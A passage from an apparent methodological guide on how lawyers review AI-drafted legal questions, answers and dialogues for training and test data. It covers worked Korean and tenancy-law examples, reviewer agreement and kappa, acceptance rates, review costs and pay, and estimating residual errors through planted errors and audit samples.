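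Suppose instead that the police stopped A on the way to the interview. The use would then be at most an attempt. Under Article 29, an attempt is punishable only where a specific provision says so, and Article 235 does this for the offences in Articles 225 to 234. Article 25 allows the court to reduce the sentence for an attempt, and Article 55 sets the reduction at half the term. The maximum would still be ten years, or five if the court chose to reduce it, but the published answer would have reached its figure through the wrong reasoning. If A had only bought the certificate and put it in a drawer, that might be only preparation, which Article 28 leaves unpunished unless another provision covers it.

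**Exceptions and neighbouring law.** The question asks about "penalties", but the answer mentions only prison. Article 237, later in the same chapter, allows the court to add up to ten years' suspension of qualifications. Someone looking for work would want to know this, because the suspension can affect eligibility for public office and positions such as company director. The English version of the article covers the forgery offences "or the execution thereof", which is probably a clumsy translation of the Korean for using the forged document. In that case, A faces the suspension too.

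Under the same court decision, showing a forged document to an accomplice who already knows about the forgery may not count as using it. The item should therefore make clear that the employer didn't know. For the same reason, B's sale to a buyer who knew about the forgery may not be a separate offence of use.

**Application to the facts.** With those facts settled, the answer applies the articles to the right people and with the right maximum. The decision is to revise the answer. The table shows a possible revision, assuming that the current Korean texts confirm the use and the reading of Article 237.

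| | Published item, condensed | Suggested revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | B forged an official document certifying qualifications, intending its use. A bought it and "attempted to use it to gain employment". | B, who is not a public official, forged a government certificate of qualifications for use as a genuine one. A bought it, knowing it was forged, and submitted it with a job application. The employer, who knew nothing of the forgery, received it but did not hire A. |
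| Question | What penalties do A and B face for using and forging the document? | What is the longest prison term each of them faces, and can the court add another penalty? |
| Answer | B: up to ten years under Article 225. A: up to ten years under Article 229. | B faces up to ten years under Article 225. A faces the same maximum under Article 229, because the use was complete when the employer received the certificate. It makes no difference that A was not hired. The court can also suspend the qualifications of both for up to ten years under Article 237. |
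| Authorities | Articles 225 and 229 | Articles 225, 229 and 237, and the Supreme Court's decision on when use is complete |
| Reason for revision | | Scenario and answer disagreed about use; A's knowledge and B's status were missing; answer omitted an additional penalty |

This revision is meant for training data. It would break KoBLEX's rules, because the answer now relies on case law. For the test set, correcting one verb in the English scenario may be enough.

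### Recording the decision

The record should name the defect and the part of the item that contains it. "Answer omits Article 237" is more useful to the developer than "Legally inaccurate" because it shows that the drafting model needed more of the chapter in its prompt. If fifty records have a similar note, the developer should change the prompt before paying for more review. The record should also keep the original wording and list every authority the reviewer opened, with its version date, so that a colleague can repeat the check.

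Accept, revise and reject don't cover every case. The forged-certificate item fits none of them until somebody reads the Korean scenario. A reviewer who has to choose will probably accept it because the answer looks reasonable, or guess at a correction. A separate status for unresolved items avoids both problems, provided somebody is responsible for resolving them. KoBLEX's Hold label partly worked this way. The team returned some held items to the process after adding the missing law.

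### What dialogues add

None of these three projects reviewed conversations. A conversation needs all the checks above and some more, because the lawyer character can give advice that is correct given all the facts known by the end but had no basis when it was given.

The deposit example can also be written as a conversation. The client writes that she moved out on 10 March and that the landlord's list of repairs came on 9 April. The lawyer character replies that the landlord has missed the 14-day deadline and should return the money. Two messages later, the client mentions that her lease ran until 31 March, so the list may have been in time.

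To find such a problem, the reviewer can list the facts on which the rule depends and mark the message in which each one appears. The deadline depends on the date the tenancy ended and the date the landlord sent the list. The reviewer then marks the first message that gives definite advice. If a decisive fact appears only after that message, the advice came too early. How the fact came up also matters. Here the client happened to mention it, so the conversation would teach a model to rely on clients to volunteer such facts. In a better version, the lawyer character asks when the tenancy ended before saying anything about the deadline.

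A lawyer character is sometimes right to give advice before collecting every detail. A conditional answer such as "If your tenancy ended on 10 March, he was too late, but I need to see the lease" is useful and correct, and a client with a court deadline tomorrow needs to hear about it immediately. Asking ten questions when two would do sets a bad example, so the reviewer should check whether each question could change the advice.

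A wrong early message does more damage than a wrong sentence in a single answer. If $c_k$ is the client's $k$-th message and $a_k$ is the lawyer's reply, a common form of training adds up the earlier formula for a question-and-answer pair over all the lawyer's replies:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid c_1, a_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, c_k)$$

The model learns to produce each reply given everything before it, so a wrong first reply becomes both an example to imitate and context for every later reply. If later replies build on it, the model also learns to stand by a mistake. If the lawyer character openly corrects the mistake in a later reply, that reply may be worth keeping, but training on the first one still teaches the error.

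Correcting only the wrong message often doesn't work, because the client has already reacted to it. After the premature advice about the deposit, the client might thank the lawyer and promise to demand the money that evening. That reply makes no sense if the reviewer replaces the advice with a question about the lease. The reviewer can cut the conversation just before the error or rewrite everything from that point. The reviewer can also mark the wrong message so that the training software doesn't train the model to produce it but keeps it as context for a good correction.

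The reviewer also needs to check the client's messages. Drafting models can write clients who give every relevant fact in their first message, organized as a lawyer would organize them, which leaves the lawyer character nothing to find out. The terse client in DeliLaw's dialogues, described earlier, is one way to avoid this. Dates, names and amounts also have to stay the same across messages unless the client corrects them.

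All this makes an error-free dialogue harder to get than an error-free single answer. If each lawyer message had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, a conversation with eight such messages would be entirely right only about 78% of the time ($0.97^8 \approx 0.78$). Real errors tend to cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to record a decision on each message instead of giving the whole conversation a single label.

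### Editing a draft or writing the answer afresh

Having a draft saves a lawyer typing but much less legal research, because the steps are the same whoever wrote the answer. A reviewer who finishes far faster than a colleague could have written the answer may have spent too little time on steps 3 and 4.

The published times suggest different depths of review. Lee and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about two and a half hours to revise 20 items and rate 60, or less than two minutes per item. Even if each rating took only one minute, that would leave four and a half minutes for each revision. This may be enough for answers that average 30 words and come with their provisions, but it leaves little time to find Article 237 or a Supreme Court decision. For LegalHalBench, four lawyers edited GPT-4-turbo's drafts and two senior lawyers checked the result. This took more than 200 hours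 for 1,988 questions, or at least six minutes each. Neither project had lawyers write comparable answers from scratch, so we can't tell how much time the drafts saved.

A small correction can leave an error that is harder to notice than the original. Hu, Gan and colleagues tested an automatic way to correct citations on 100 difficult questions for which models could not reliably name the right statutes. They collected answers from three models, and software replaced each statute cited with the most similar real one from a database. Three legal practitioners judged the replacements accurate for 84%, 83% and 74% of the answers, depending on the model. In the rest, the software had replaced a made-up or mistaken citation with a real provision that was still wrong. The failure rate should be lower on ordinary questions. A lawyer can make the same mistake by correcting an article number and leaving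 the surrounding reasoning alone.

A sensible rule is to edit an answer when its conclusion and governing provision are both right, and to rewrite it from scratch when either is wrong. In the forged-certificate item both were right, so the lawyer only had to add facts and a penalty. In the deposit item the conclusion was wrong. Changing "No" to "Yes" would leave an explanation that argues for the opposite result, and little of the draft would remain once the lawyer had recalculated the deadline and dealt with the early departure. An answer that cites an invented authority usually needs rewriting too, because its reasoning may depend on a rule that doesn't exist.

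A middle course is for the lawyer to read the question, write down the governing provision and a one-line conclusion, and only then read the draft. If the two agree, the lawyer edits the draft. If they don't, either the draft is wrong or the lawyer has missed something. *CrossLex* did something similar with three models, which answered each question without seeing the proposed answer. An item went on to the lawyers only if all three models agreed and their citations matched the approved sources. A rule this strict also discards sound questions that one of the models got wrong, and those may be the questions a new model most needs to learn from. When a lawyer disagrees with the draft, the lawyer can spend more time on the item instead of discarding it.

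## Who reviews, how far they agree and what they reject

A reviewer who works alone can follow every step in the previous section and still make a mistake without ever noticing. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing better-qualified reviewers or having more than one person judge each item. They usually publish how often the reviewers agreed, how many drafts they kept, or both, but neither figure measures how much of the law in the dataset is stated correctly.

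### Students, graduates and practising lawyers

Many of the "legal experts" in papers on legal AI are law students. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a test set on Chinese business regulation, used senior undergraduates in law and postgraduates in legal informatics. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used eight master's students in criminal law, with a law professor to settle disputes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used two senior law students and one fully qualified lawyer for a test set on amended German statutes. KoBLEX also used students and graduates for its first round, whereas practising lawyers did all the editing for LegalHalBench.

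Students are a reasonable choice for some of this work. One *Legal-DC* draft gave the validity of a food business licence as three years, when the regulation sets it at five. Anyone careful can catch that by checking the regulation. Someone who has never handled a case is less likely to notice an exception in a different act. Specialisation may matter as much as seniority, since a master's student in criminal law has probably thought about the limits of self-defence more recently than a commercial lawyer with 20 years in practice.

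None of these projects published a comparison of students' and practising lawyers' decisions on the same items, so they don't show how much experience improves a review. A developer could find out fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same 100 items and asking a specialist to examine every item on which they disagree.

### *Legal-DC*: from 4,800 drafts to 2,475 items

Li and colleagues wanted questions that a business might ask, each answerable from one of 480 Chinese laws, regulations and departmental rules. They first had two models draft questions and answers for 50 of the documents, then judged the results by hand. ERNIE-4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, gave accurate answers 91% of the time, against 83% for GPT-3.5. ERNIE-4.0 then wrote ten items for each of the 480 documents, 4,800 in all.

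After two hours of training, five reviewers took 96 documents each and spent an average of 6.2 hours on them. For each document, they read the ten drafts and then the full text. They kept a draft only if businesses would often need the answer, the question was clear, and the document fully supported the answer. They rejected 1,680 drafts. For each one they kept, they recorded the type of question and marked the supporting clause.

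| Reason | Drafts rejected | Share of all 4,800 | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triviality | 650 | 13.5% | Asks about a minor clause, such as the date a regulation takes effect |
| Inaccuracy | 490 | 10.2% | Answer contradicts the document, as with the three-year food licence |
| Ambiguity | 311 | 6.5% | Question has several readings and no definite answer |
| Redundancy | 229 | 4.8% | Nearly repeats another question on the same document |

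Fewer than a third of the rejections were for wrong answers. The true number may be higher, because the table lists only one fault per draft, and a reviewer who has dismissed a question as trivial has little reason to check its answer. Still, 10% is close to the 9% that the team had found inaccurate in its trial with ERNIE-4.0. A developer of training data might keep some of the questions in the table's first row, since the date a regulation takes effect can decide a real case.

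A single reviewer made each of these decisions, but the project director checked a random 10% of each reviewer's documents, and a group discussed the ambiguous cases. If fewer than four drafts for a document passed review, the reviewer wrote new ones.

The 3,120 remaining items went to a second, blind round, in which reviewers did not see the first round's annotations. Five new people with the same backgrounds took part. Two of them independently reviewed each document's items, and an arbitrator with three years' experience settled their disagreements. They also corrected the question types and marked clauses from the first round. (It's unclear how they did this without seeing them. Perhaps they annotated the items afresh and somebody compared the versions.)

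The final dataset has 2,475 items, 645 fewer than entered the second round. The second reviewers also replaced weak questions and added new ones, so they must have removed at least 645 items, or a fifth of those a trained reviewer had already approved. Li and colleagues don't explain these removals, many of which may have been for triviality. At most 52% of ERNIE-4.0's drafts survived. The exact share is unknown because the final dataset includes questions that people wrote, and the published counts don't show how many.

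The second round covered only items that had passed the first, so the second pair of reviewers could not recover a good draft that the first reviewer had wrongly rejected. They could also infer that a colleague had approved every item they saw, which gave them a reason to check less carefully. Mixing in some rejected drafts would have addressed both problems.

### Double review with a professor for the disputes

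Wang and colleagues had two people judge every item from the start. Each item is a pair of descriptions of a criminal case, used to correct and test models. In one description, the facts establish the charge. In the other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has changed one decisive condition so that they no longer do, for example by adding that the defendant acted in self-defence. The model also reviewed its altered versions and had up to two attempts to repair those that failed. The team began with 20,055 cases, and 12,564 pairs reached the human reviewers.

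The team divided these pairs into four equal batches and gave each batch to two students, who did not see each other's decisions. The students kept or discarded each pair and wrote a short reason for every discard. They checked, among other things, that the new fact was legally sufficient and that it covered every act that could establish the charge. For example, if a defendant stole from three shops, a version in which he honestly believed that one of the stolen items was his own would still leave two thefts.

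The students' decision stood if they agreed. Any pair they disagreed on went straight to the professor, who had 13 years' experience in criminal law and could read the students' reasons. The students agreed on 11,072 pairs (88%) and disagreed on 1,492. The team kept 11,478 pairs and discarded 1,086.

This arrangement saves the professor's time for the 12% of pairs that the students dispute, but nobody senior reads the other 88%. Suppose each student notices 70% of bad pairs, independently of the other. Both notice and reject 49% of the bad pairs ($0.7^2$). Only one student notices another 42% ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$), and the professor decides those. Both miss the remaining 9% ($0.3^2$), which enter the dataset. The real share that both miss would probably be higher, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. The professor could estimate it by reading a random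 sample of the pairs that both students kept.

### Why acceptance rates are not comparable

Prior and colleagues accepted only 312 of 697 drafts, or 45%. In their test set, the right answer depends on which version of a statute was in force at the time of the events. They give four main reasons for rejection:

- The amendment had changed only the wording of the provision and not its substance.
- The question was really several independent questions.
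- The old and new versions led to the same legal result.
- The answer contained a legal error.

Only the last of these is about getting the law wrong, and the team doesn't report how many drafts fell under each. A draft with a flawless answer still had to be rejected if the amendment made no difference to the outcome.

| | Li and colleagues, first round | Prior and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
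|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 4,800 | 697 | 12,564 |
| Kept | 3,120 (65%) | 312 (45%) | 11,478 (91%) |
| Model check before human review | None described | Whether the amendment was substantive | Full review of each draft, with repairs |
| Drafting task | Question answerable from one document | Question whose answer turns on an amendment | Changed fact that defeats a criminal charge |
| Reasons for rejection besides wrong law | Trivial, ambiguous or redundant question | Cosmetic amendment, several questions in one, same result under both versions | Too much rewriting, contradictory facts, text that reveals the outcome |

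DeepSeek's 91% covers only the pairs left after the automatic review. Counting every source case, each of which could have yielded one pair, lowers the figure to 57%. The German task, given to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was also harder, since the model had to build a story around a change in the law and, in some items, combine several provisions. The rates therefore don't show that DeepSeek drafts twice as well as Gemini. They depend just as much on the reasons for which reviewers reject drafts. If the *Legal-DC* reviewers had rejected drafts only for inaccuracy, they would have kept about 90% in the first round instead of 65%.

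A high acceptance rate can also come from lenient reviewers, so the rate is more useful within a single project. If the reviewers and instructions stay the same and acceptance drops from 85% to 70% after a prompt change, the new prompt is probably worse.

### What kappa measures

Two reviewers who keep nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the items. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two people, tries to correct for this:

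$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the reviewers made the same decision, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept and rejected items at their usual rate but chose the items at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

The table shows two invented batches of 100 items. Reviewers A and B agree on 90 items in both.

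| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 60 | 90 |
| Both reject | 30 | 0 |
| Only A keeps | 5 | 5 |
| Only B keeps | 5 | 5 |
| $p_o$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $p_e$ | $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$ | $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ |
| Kappa | 0.78 | −0.05 |

In the mixed batch, each reviewer keeps 65 items, so they would agree on about 55 by chance, and they agree on far more. In the mostly good batch, each keeps 95, so they would agree on about 90 by chance, which is about as many as they do agree on.

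*IndicIPR-QA* (Islam and Abulaish, 2026) is a dataset of 4,462 questions on Indian intellectual property law, with answers copied word for word from the statutes. GPT-4o wrote the items, and two law graduates later rated 200 of them, all from the test set, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). An item was jointly acceptable if both graduates gave it at least a 2.

| Criterion | Jointly acceptable | Weighted kappa |
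|---|---|---|
| Clear question | 99.0% | 0.051 |
| Correct answer | 95.0% | 0.328 |
| Shortest sufficient answer | 75.5% | 0.613 |

Weighted kappa penalises a difference between 1 and 3 more heavily than one between 2 and 3. Without the weighting, kappa for clarity was −0.008. The criteria rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns, with the graduates' highest kappa on the criterion with the most bad items. Both graduates found 198 of the 200 questions acceptably clear, which left little variation for them to agree about, so the low kappa for clarity does not mean that those ratings were worthless.

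Still, when two reviewers almost never reject the same item, their ratings give little evidence that they would recognise a bad one. Wang and colleagues report no kappa, but their counts limit what it could have been. A total of 1,086 pairs were discarded, so the students can't have agreed to discard more than that. If the two students in each batch discarded at similar rates, kappa was between about −0.06 and 0.52, despite the 88% agreement. Both students wanted to discard at most 42% of the pairs that at least one of them wanted to discard. In a smaller test set from the same project, two reviewers agreed on 194 of 200 cases and the team discarded none, so all 194 agreements were decisions to keep and kappa can't have been above zero.

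Li and colleagues report high kappas of 0.83 for selecting items, 0.87 for the type of question and 0.91 for the supporting passage. They don't explain which reviewers' decisions these figures compare. The last figure is less surprising than it looks, because the reviewers had to find the passage in one supplied document. Agreement can be much lower when the legal basis is open. Prior and colleagues compared a model's scores for 192 answers with those of a legal expert, and kappa was 0.860 for whether the outcome was right but only 0.549 for whether the answer cited the necessary provisions. (That is agreement between a person and a model, and two lawyers might do better.)

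A developer should publish the four counts from the worked table along with kappa. The counts fit on one line and let readers see whether a low kappa comes from confused reviewers or from a shortage of bad items.

### When the reviewers are scoring, not sorting

Numerical scores leave more room for disagreement. For *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a test built from law exams at the University of Zurich, three legal experts independently scored 50 AI-written answers from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. They compared each answer with a reference solution, which reviewers of new training data usually don't have.

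| Pair of experts | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.14 |

The third pair had the highest correlation and the widest gap. Correlation measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together, not whether one is consistently harsher. If one expert always gave three points fewer than another, their correlation would be perfect. But with a pass mark of 6, they would disagree about every answer the more generous expert scored 6, 7 or 8.

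With gaps of about two points between reviewers, whether many borderline items pass would depend on who reviews them. That is another reason to prefer the veto described in the previous section to a pass mark. If a developer uses scores, all reviewers should first score some of the same items so that the developer can see who scores harshly.

### Why agreement is not correctness

A high kappa doesn't show that two reviewers are right, because they may both have overlooked the same exception. The risk is greater with drafted answers, because both reviewers start from the same text. In the deposit example, two lawyers who accept the draft's starting date for the 14 days will agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

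*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions influence annotators. In the experiment, 410 people labelled texts in tasks with more than one plausible answer, and some of them saw a suggested label. They often adopted it, enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. Models also scored higher when tested against the resulting labels. The annotators were crowdworkers doing subjective tasks, and a lawyer who can check a statute has firmer grounds for rejecting a suggestion. But legal questions with two defensible answers resemble those tasks, and two reviewers may agree on them mainly because both deferred to the draft. Their agreement is more informative if each writes down a conclusion before reading the draft, as the previous section suggested.

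Missing context can mislead both reviewers in the same way. Islam and Abulaish report that their audit screen cut off long statutory passages. If an exception came after the cut, two careful graduates could both approve an answer that ignored it. (The audit also removed nothing from the dataset. It took place after construction, so 36 items with answers that both graduates rated as too long are still in it.)

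Closeness to other experts has the same weakness as a measure of quality. Fan and colleagues tested whether a panel of three models could stand in for a human expert. For each of 50 exam answers, they checked whether the panel's score or one expert's score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The panel was closer on 34 to 37 answers, depending on which expert it was compared with. The team took this as statistical justification for using the panel, which may well be good enough for ranking models on an exam. However, an expert who correctly spots a flaw that the other two missed does badly on this test, and developers of training data need that kind of expert most.

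Some agreement figures contain no information. If three reviewers each choose "keep" or "reject", at least two of them must make the same choice, so "at least two of three reviewers agreed" is true of every item, even if all three tossed coins. A rule that specifies which answer they must agree on is informative, because an item can fail it. KoBLEX, for example, required two of three experts to confirm that a question needed all its provisions.

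A longer scale helps only a little. Besides the human audit, Islam and Abulaish had three small models rate all 4,462 items from 1 to 3, and used any score that at least two of the models shared. If the models had chosen scores at random, at least two would have matched 78% of the time. All three gave identical scores on all four criteria for only 8% of the items. Under the shared scores, only 26 items were poor, while one model alone had flagged 222. When three people decide whether to keep or reject each item, a developer should report how often all three agreed and how many rejections were unanimous.

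### Reviewers who use AI

All these arrangements assume that the reviewers do the work themselves, which isn't always so. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who lost their work on OpenAI projects because they used AI to do it. One of them admitted this to Cox and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another contractor said that people do it "all the time" and that it is the surest way to be removed.

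Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, the recruiting company that also hires lawyers to refine AI-generated legal text. Mercor told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. Cox does not identify any of the contractors as lawyers.

Cox also obtained instructions for the people who check other contractors' work. Checkers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation, or rely on AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Instead, they look for an overall pattern. Contractors said the signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Checkers must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

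Nobody seems to have published a rate for lawyers. The nearest evidence concerns crowdworkers who write free text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected such text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses, and the share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. This is the share of researchers who had ever seen the problem, not the share of workers who cause it. For the latter, they cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions. Lawyers have professional reputations to protect and may do it less, but they also have well-paid alternatives to a dull task. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill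 in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to refrain.)

AI use is harder to detect in legal review than in free text. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast completion, but a decision to keep or reject an item has no writing style, and a reviewer can wait ten minutes before clicking. Two reviewers who paste every item into the same chatbot will tend to give the same verdicts, so agreement statistics such as kappa may rise when they stop reading. Kappa is better at detecting reviewers who click at random. A fourth contractor told Cox that he or she sometimes did this, and at other times deliberately chose the worst response.

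The harm is that the developer pays for a human check and gets another model filter, with the blind spots described earlier. A lawyer who uses an AI search tool to find a neighbouring exception and then reads it in the statute may do a better review than one who doesn't. The developer could openly allow this, provide the tool and log the searches. Reviewers would still need to list the authorities they opened, because a colleague can check that list against the statute even if a chatbot wrote it.

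## What review costs and how much of the data to sample

Developers pay lawyers to read the drafts they reject as well as the ones they keep. Each item that ends up in the dataset therefore costs

$$\frac{\text{hourly rate} \times \text{hours per draft} \times \text{number of reviewers}}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

Suppose two lawyers, each paid $100 an hour, spend 15 minutes apiece reviewing every draft and keep 45% of the drafts, the share that Prior and colleagues kept for their German test set. Reviewing a draft costs $50, so each accepted draft costs $50 ÷ 0.45, or about $111.

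Raising the acceptance rate to 90% would halve the cost per accepted item to about $56. A better drafting prompt can raise the rate, as can a model filter that removes bad drafts before the lawyers see them. Lenient reviewers save just as much, but by accepting items that are wrong, so a developer who judges review teams by cost per accepted item will end up favouring the lenient ones.

Review also costs less if the second lawyer reads only the drafts the first has kept. If the first keeps 60% of the drafts and the second keeps 75% of those, the final share is still 45%, but the average draft gets 1.6 readings instead of two, and an accepted item costs about $89. However, nobody can then restore a good draft that the first lawyer wrongly rejected, a problem *Legal-DC* ran into.

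The formula leaves out the costs of training, arbitration and management, which can be substantial. It also leaves out the cost of AI drafting, which is small. GPT-4-turbo's answers to the 1,988 questions in LegalHalBench cost about $111 in total, or less than six cents each. (The match with the $111 above is a coincidence.) Lawyers then spent more than 200 hours on those answers. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, their time would have cost at least $20,000, or about $10 a question.

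### What lawyers earn

Mercor, the recruiting company, puts lawyers' pay at $55 to $150 or more an hour in *Explore open AI roles for lawyers*, with $55 to $135 for generalist projects and $100 to $150 for specialists in fields such as patents or compliance. Its individual adverts offer $100 for senior associates and above in *Experienced - Lawyers* and $130 to $145 for lawyers in the United States and Canada in *Lawyers*. Some offers are much higher. In August, OpenTrain AI (2026) advertised $140 to $350 for licensed American attorneys, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney.

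The highest offers are a poor basis for a budget. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, tracks the median rates advertised on the platforms' public job boards. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median for law roles ranged from $20 an hour on the lowest-paying of 11 platforms to $141 on the highest, probably in part because the platforms hire in different countries. In the worked example, an accepted item would cost about $22 at the lower rate and $157 at the higher. The developer also has to pay the recruiting company's fee, which the adverts don't show.

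Pay varies widely even within one country. For KoBLEX, Lee and colleagues set a rate of 40,000 won an hour (about $30), roughly four times the Korean minimum wage, for a group that included law students and graduates. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, another Korean team, Lee, On and colleagues (2025), hired seven licensed lawyers at more than six times that rate, 264,000 won (about $187). To build their dataset, LEGIT, a model converted Korean court judgments into a statement of facts and a checklist of the legal issues the court decided. The lawyers used the checklists to judge 44 AI-written predictions of how a court would rule.

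### From 11 seconds to three hours

In the first round of *Legal-DC*, Li and colleagues paid each reviewer $100 to handle 960 drafts. This took an average of 6.2 hours, or about 23 seconds a draft, so reviewers earned about $16 an hour. In that time they also had to read the regulations, mark the supporting clause for every draft they kept, and write new questions for documents with too few good ones, so they had less than four minutes on average for each regulation and its ten drafts.

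The second round was faster still. Two people reviewed each of the 3,120 remaining items, so each of the five reviewers had about 1,250. They took 3.8 hours on average, or 11 seconds an item. (The schedule allowed two weeks for training and the first round, so the published hours may understate the real ones.)

In 23 seconds, a reviewer can recognise a trivial or repeated question, or compare a number in the answer with a clause already on the screen. A reviewer could catch the food licence with the wrong period of validity this way, but would not have time to look for an exception in a neighbouring clause, find a definition in another act, or check whether the regulation has changed. At this pace, a reviewer of the forged-certificate item would have seen that Articles 225 and 229 matched the answer and moved on. A flat fee adds an incentive to rush, because a reviewer who finishes in half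 the time earns twice as much per hour.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test set of 850 questions on practical legal work, reports the longest published time, about three hours a question. Its experts turned real cases into realistic queries and wrote the reference answers rather than reviewing drafts, and a second expert then reviewed each case blind. The paper puts the labour cost at more than 100 yuan (about $14) a question. Over three hours, 100 yuan is less than $5 an hour, so the true cost may have been well above this minimum. At $100 an hour, three hours would cost $300.

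| Dataset (all test sets) | Work done | Time per item, per person | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal-DC*, second round | Recheck items and marked clauses | 11 seconds | About $26, if the fee was again $100 |
| *Legal-DC*, first round | Keep or reject drafts, mark clauses | 23 seconds | About $16 |
| KoBLEX | Revise some items, rate others | Under 2 minutes (estimate) | About $30 |
| LegalHalBench | Edit drafts, then senior check | At least 6 minutes, all lawyers combined | Not given |
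| LEGIT | Judge AI predictions against a checklist | About 9 minutes | About $187 |
| *PLawBench* | Write queries and answers, then check | About 3 hours, probably all experts combined | Not given |

The LEGIT figure assumes that one lawyer in each of the two groups read each prediction. The longest time in the table is nearly 1,000 times the shortest, while pay varies far less. Much of the variation in time reflects different tasks, but a developer's budget still depends more on how thorough the review is than on the hourly rate.

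KoBLEX shows how much filtering drafts with a model can save on human review. Lee and colleagues paid about $75 for 20 revisions and 60 ratings. Each review took one revision and three ratings, so it cost about $3.75. At that price, reviewing all 3,035 drafts would have cost about $11,400. GPT-4o's two checks reduced the number to 816, which would have cost about $3,100 to review. The team then set aside most of the simpler questions and sent only 280 to reviewers, which would have cost about $1,050, or $4.65 for each of the 226 items kept. A developer of training data would save less, because many of the drafts were removed only because they were too easy for a test.

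### How many errors remain

Whether a given level of spending is enough depends on how many errors it leaves. Suppose a developer has 10,000 drafts, 10% of which are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. They remove 800 and miss 200, and the remaining 9,200 items have a residual error rate of 2.2%. In general, if a share $e$ of the drafts is wrong and the catch rate is $c$, the residual error rate is

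$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

This assumes that reviewers remove the incorrect items they find and keep all the good ones. If they instead correct those items properly, 200 errors remain in 10,000 items, or 2.0%.

A second reviewer with the same catch rate, working independently, would find 160 of the 200 missed errors, leaving 40 errors in 9,040 items, or 0.44%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same items as the first, all 200 errors stay in. Real pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere in between. A second reviewer who noticed 30% of what the first had missed would leave 140 errors, or 1.5%.

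At $25 a reading, the first review costs $250,000 and removes 800 errors, about $310 per error. The independent second review costs $230,000 and removes 160, about $1,440 per error. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the errors the first missed, the cost rises to about $3,830 per error removed. Improving the drafts may be a better use of the money. If better prompts and sources cut the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 5%, a single review would leave an error rate of about 1.0%.

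### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

All these results depend on the catch rate, which the developer can't read off the review records, because they contain only the errors that reviewers found. The next section looks at catch rates that researchers have measured. A developer can also measure the rate for its own reviewers by planting errors:

1. A specialist picks items that are known to be right.
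2. The specialist changes one thing in each, such as the start of a deadline or an exception that the answer needs.
3. The developer mixes these items into the normal work without telling the reviewers which ones they are.
4. The developer counts how many the reviewers catch, and takes all of them out of the dataset.

The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. Invented statutes are easy to plant, but they are also easy to notice, so a test full of them would overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. It is better to use errors that specialists have found in earlier batches from the same drafting model. The developer should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, since reviewers may notice nearly every wrong article number and still miss half of the omitted exceptions.

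The test also needs sound items that a specialist has checked, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. It should also be reasonably large. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. In the example with 10,000 drafts, that range corresponds to a residual error rate from about 3.6% down to 1.1%.

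When two people review every item independently, their overlap gives another estimate of the catch rate. Suppose each finds 80 wrong items in a batch, with 64 in common. The second reviewer has found 64 of the first reviewer's 80, which suggests a catch rate of 80% and a total of about 100 wrong items. Together they have found 96, so about four remain. This works only if they miss different things. If they share a blind spot, the overlap might be 76 items and the estimated total about 84. They would have found 84 between them, so they would seem to have found everything. Planted errors can expose a shared blind spot, but only if someone thinks to plant that kind of error.

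### Audit samples

An audit sample estimates the quality of a dataset without reviewing all of it again. After the review, the developer draws items at random and has them checked closely. If a share $p$ of the dataset is bad, the chance of finding no bad items in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. With 3% bad and a sample of 100, that chance is about 5%. So if all 100 items are clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% of the dataset is bad. In a dataset of 10,000, that could still be 300 items. For a clean sample of $n$ items, the 95% upper limit on the bad share is about $3/n$.

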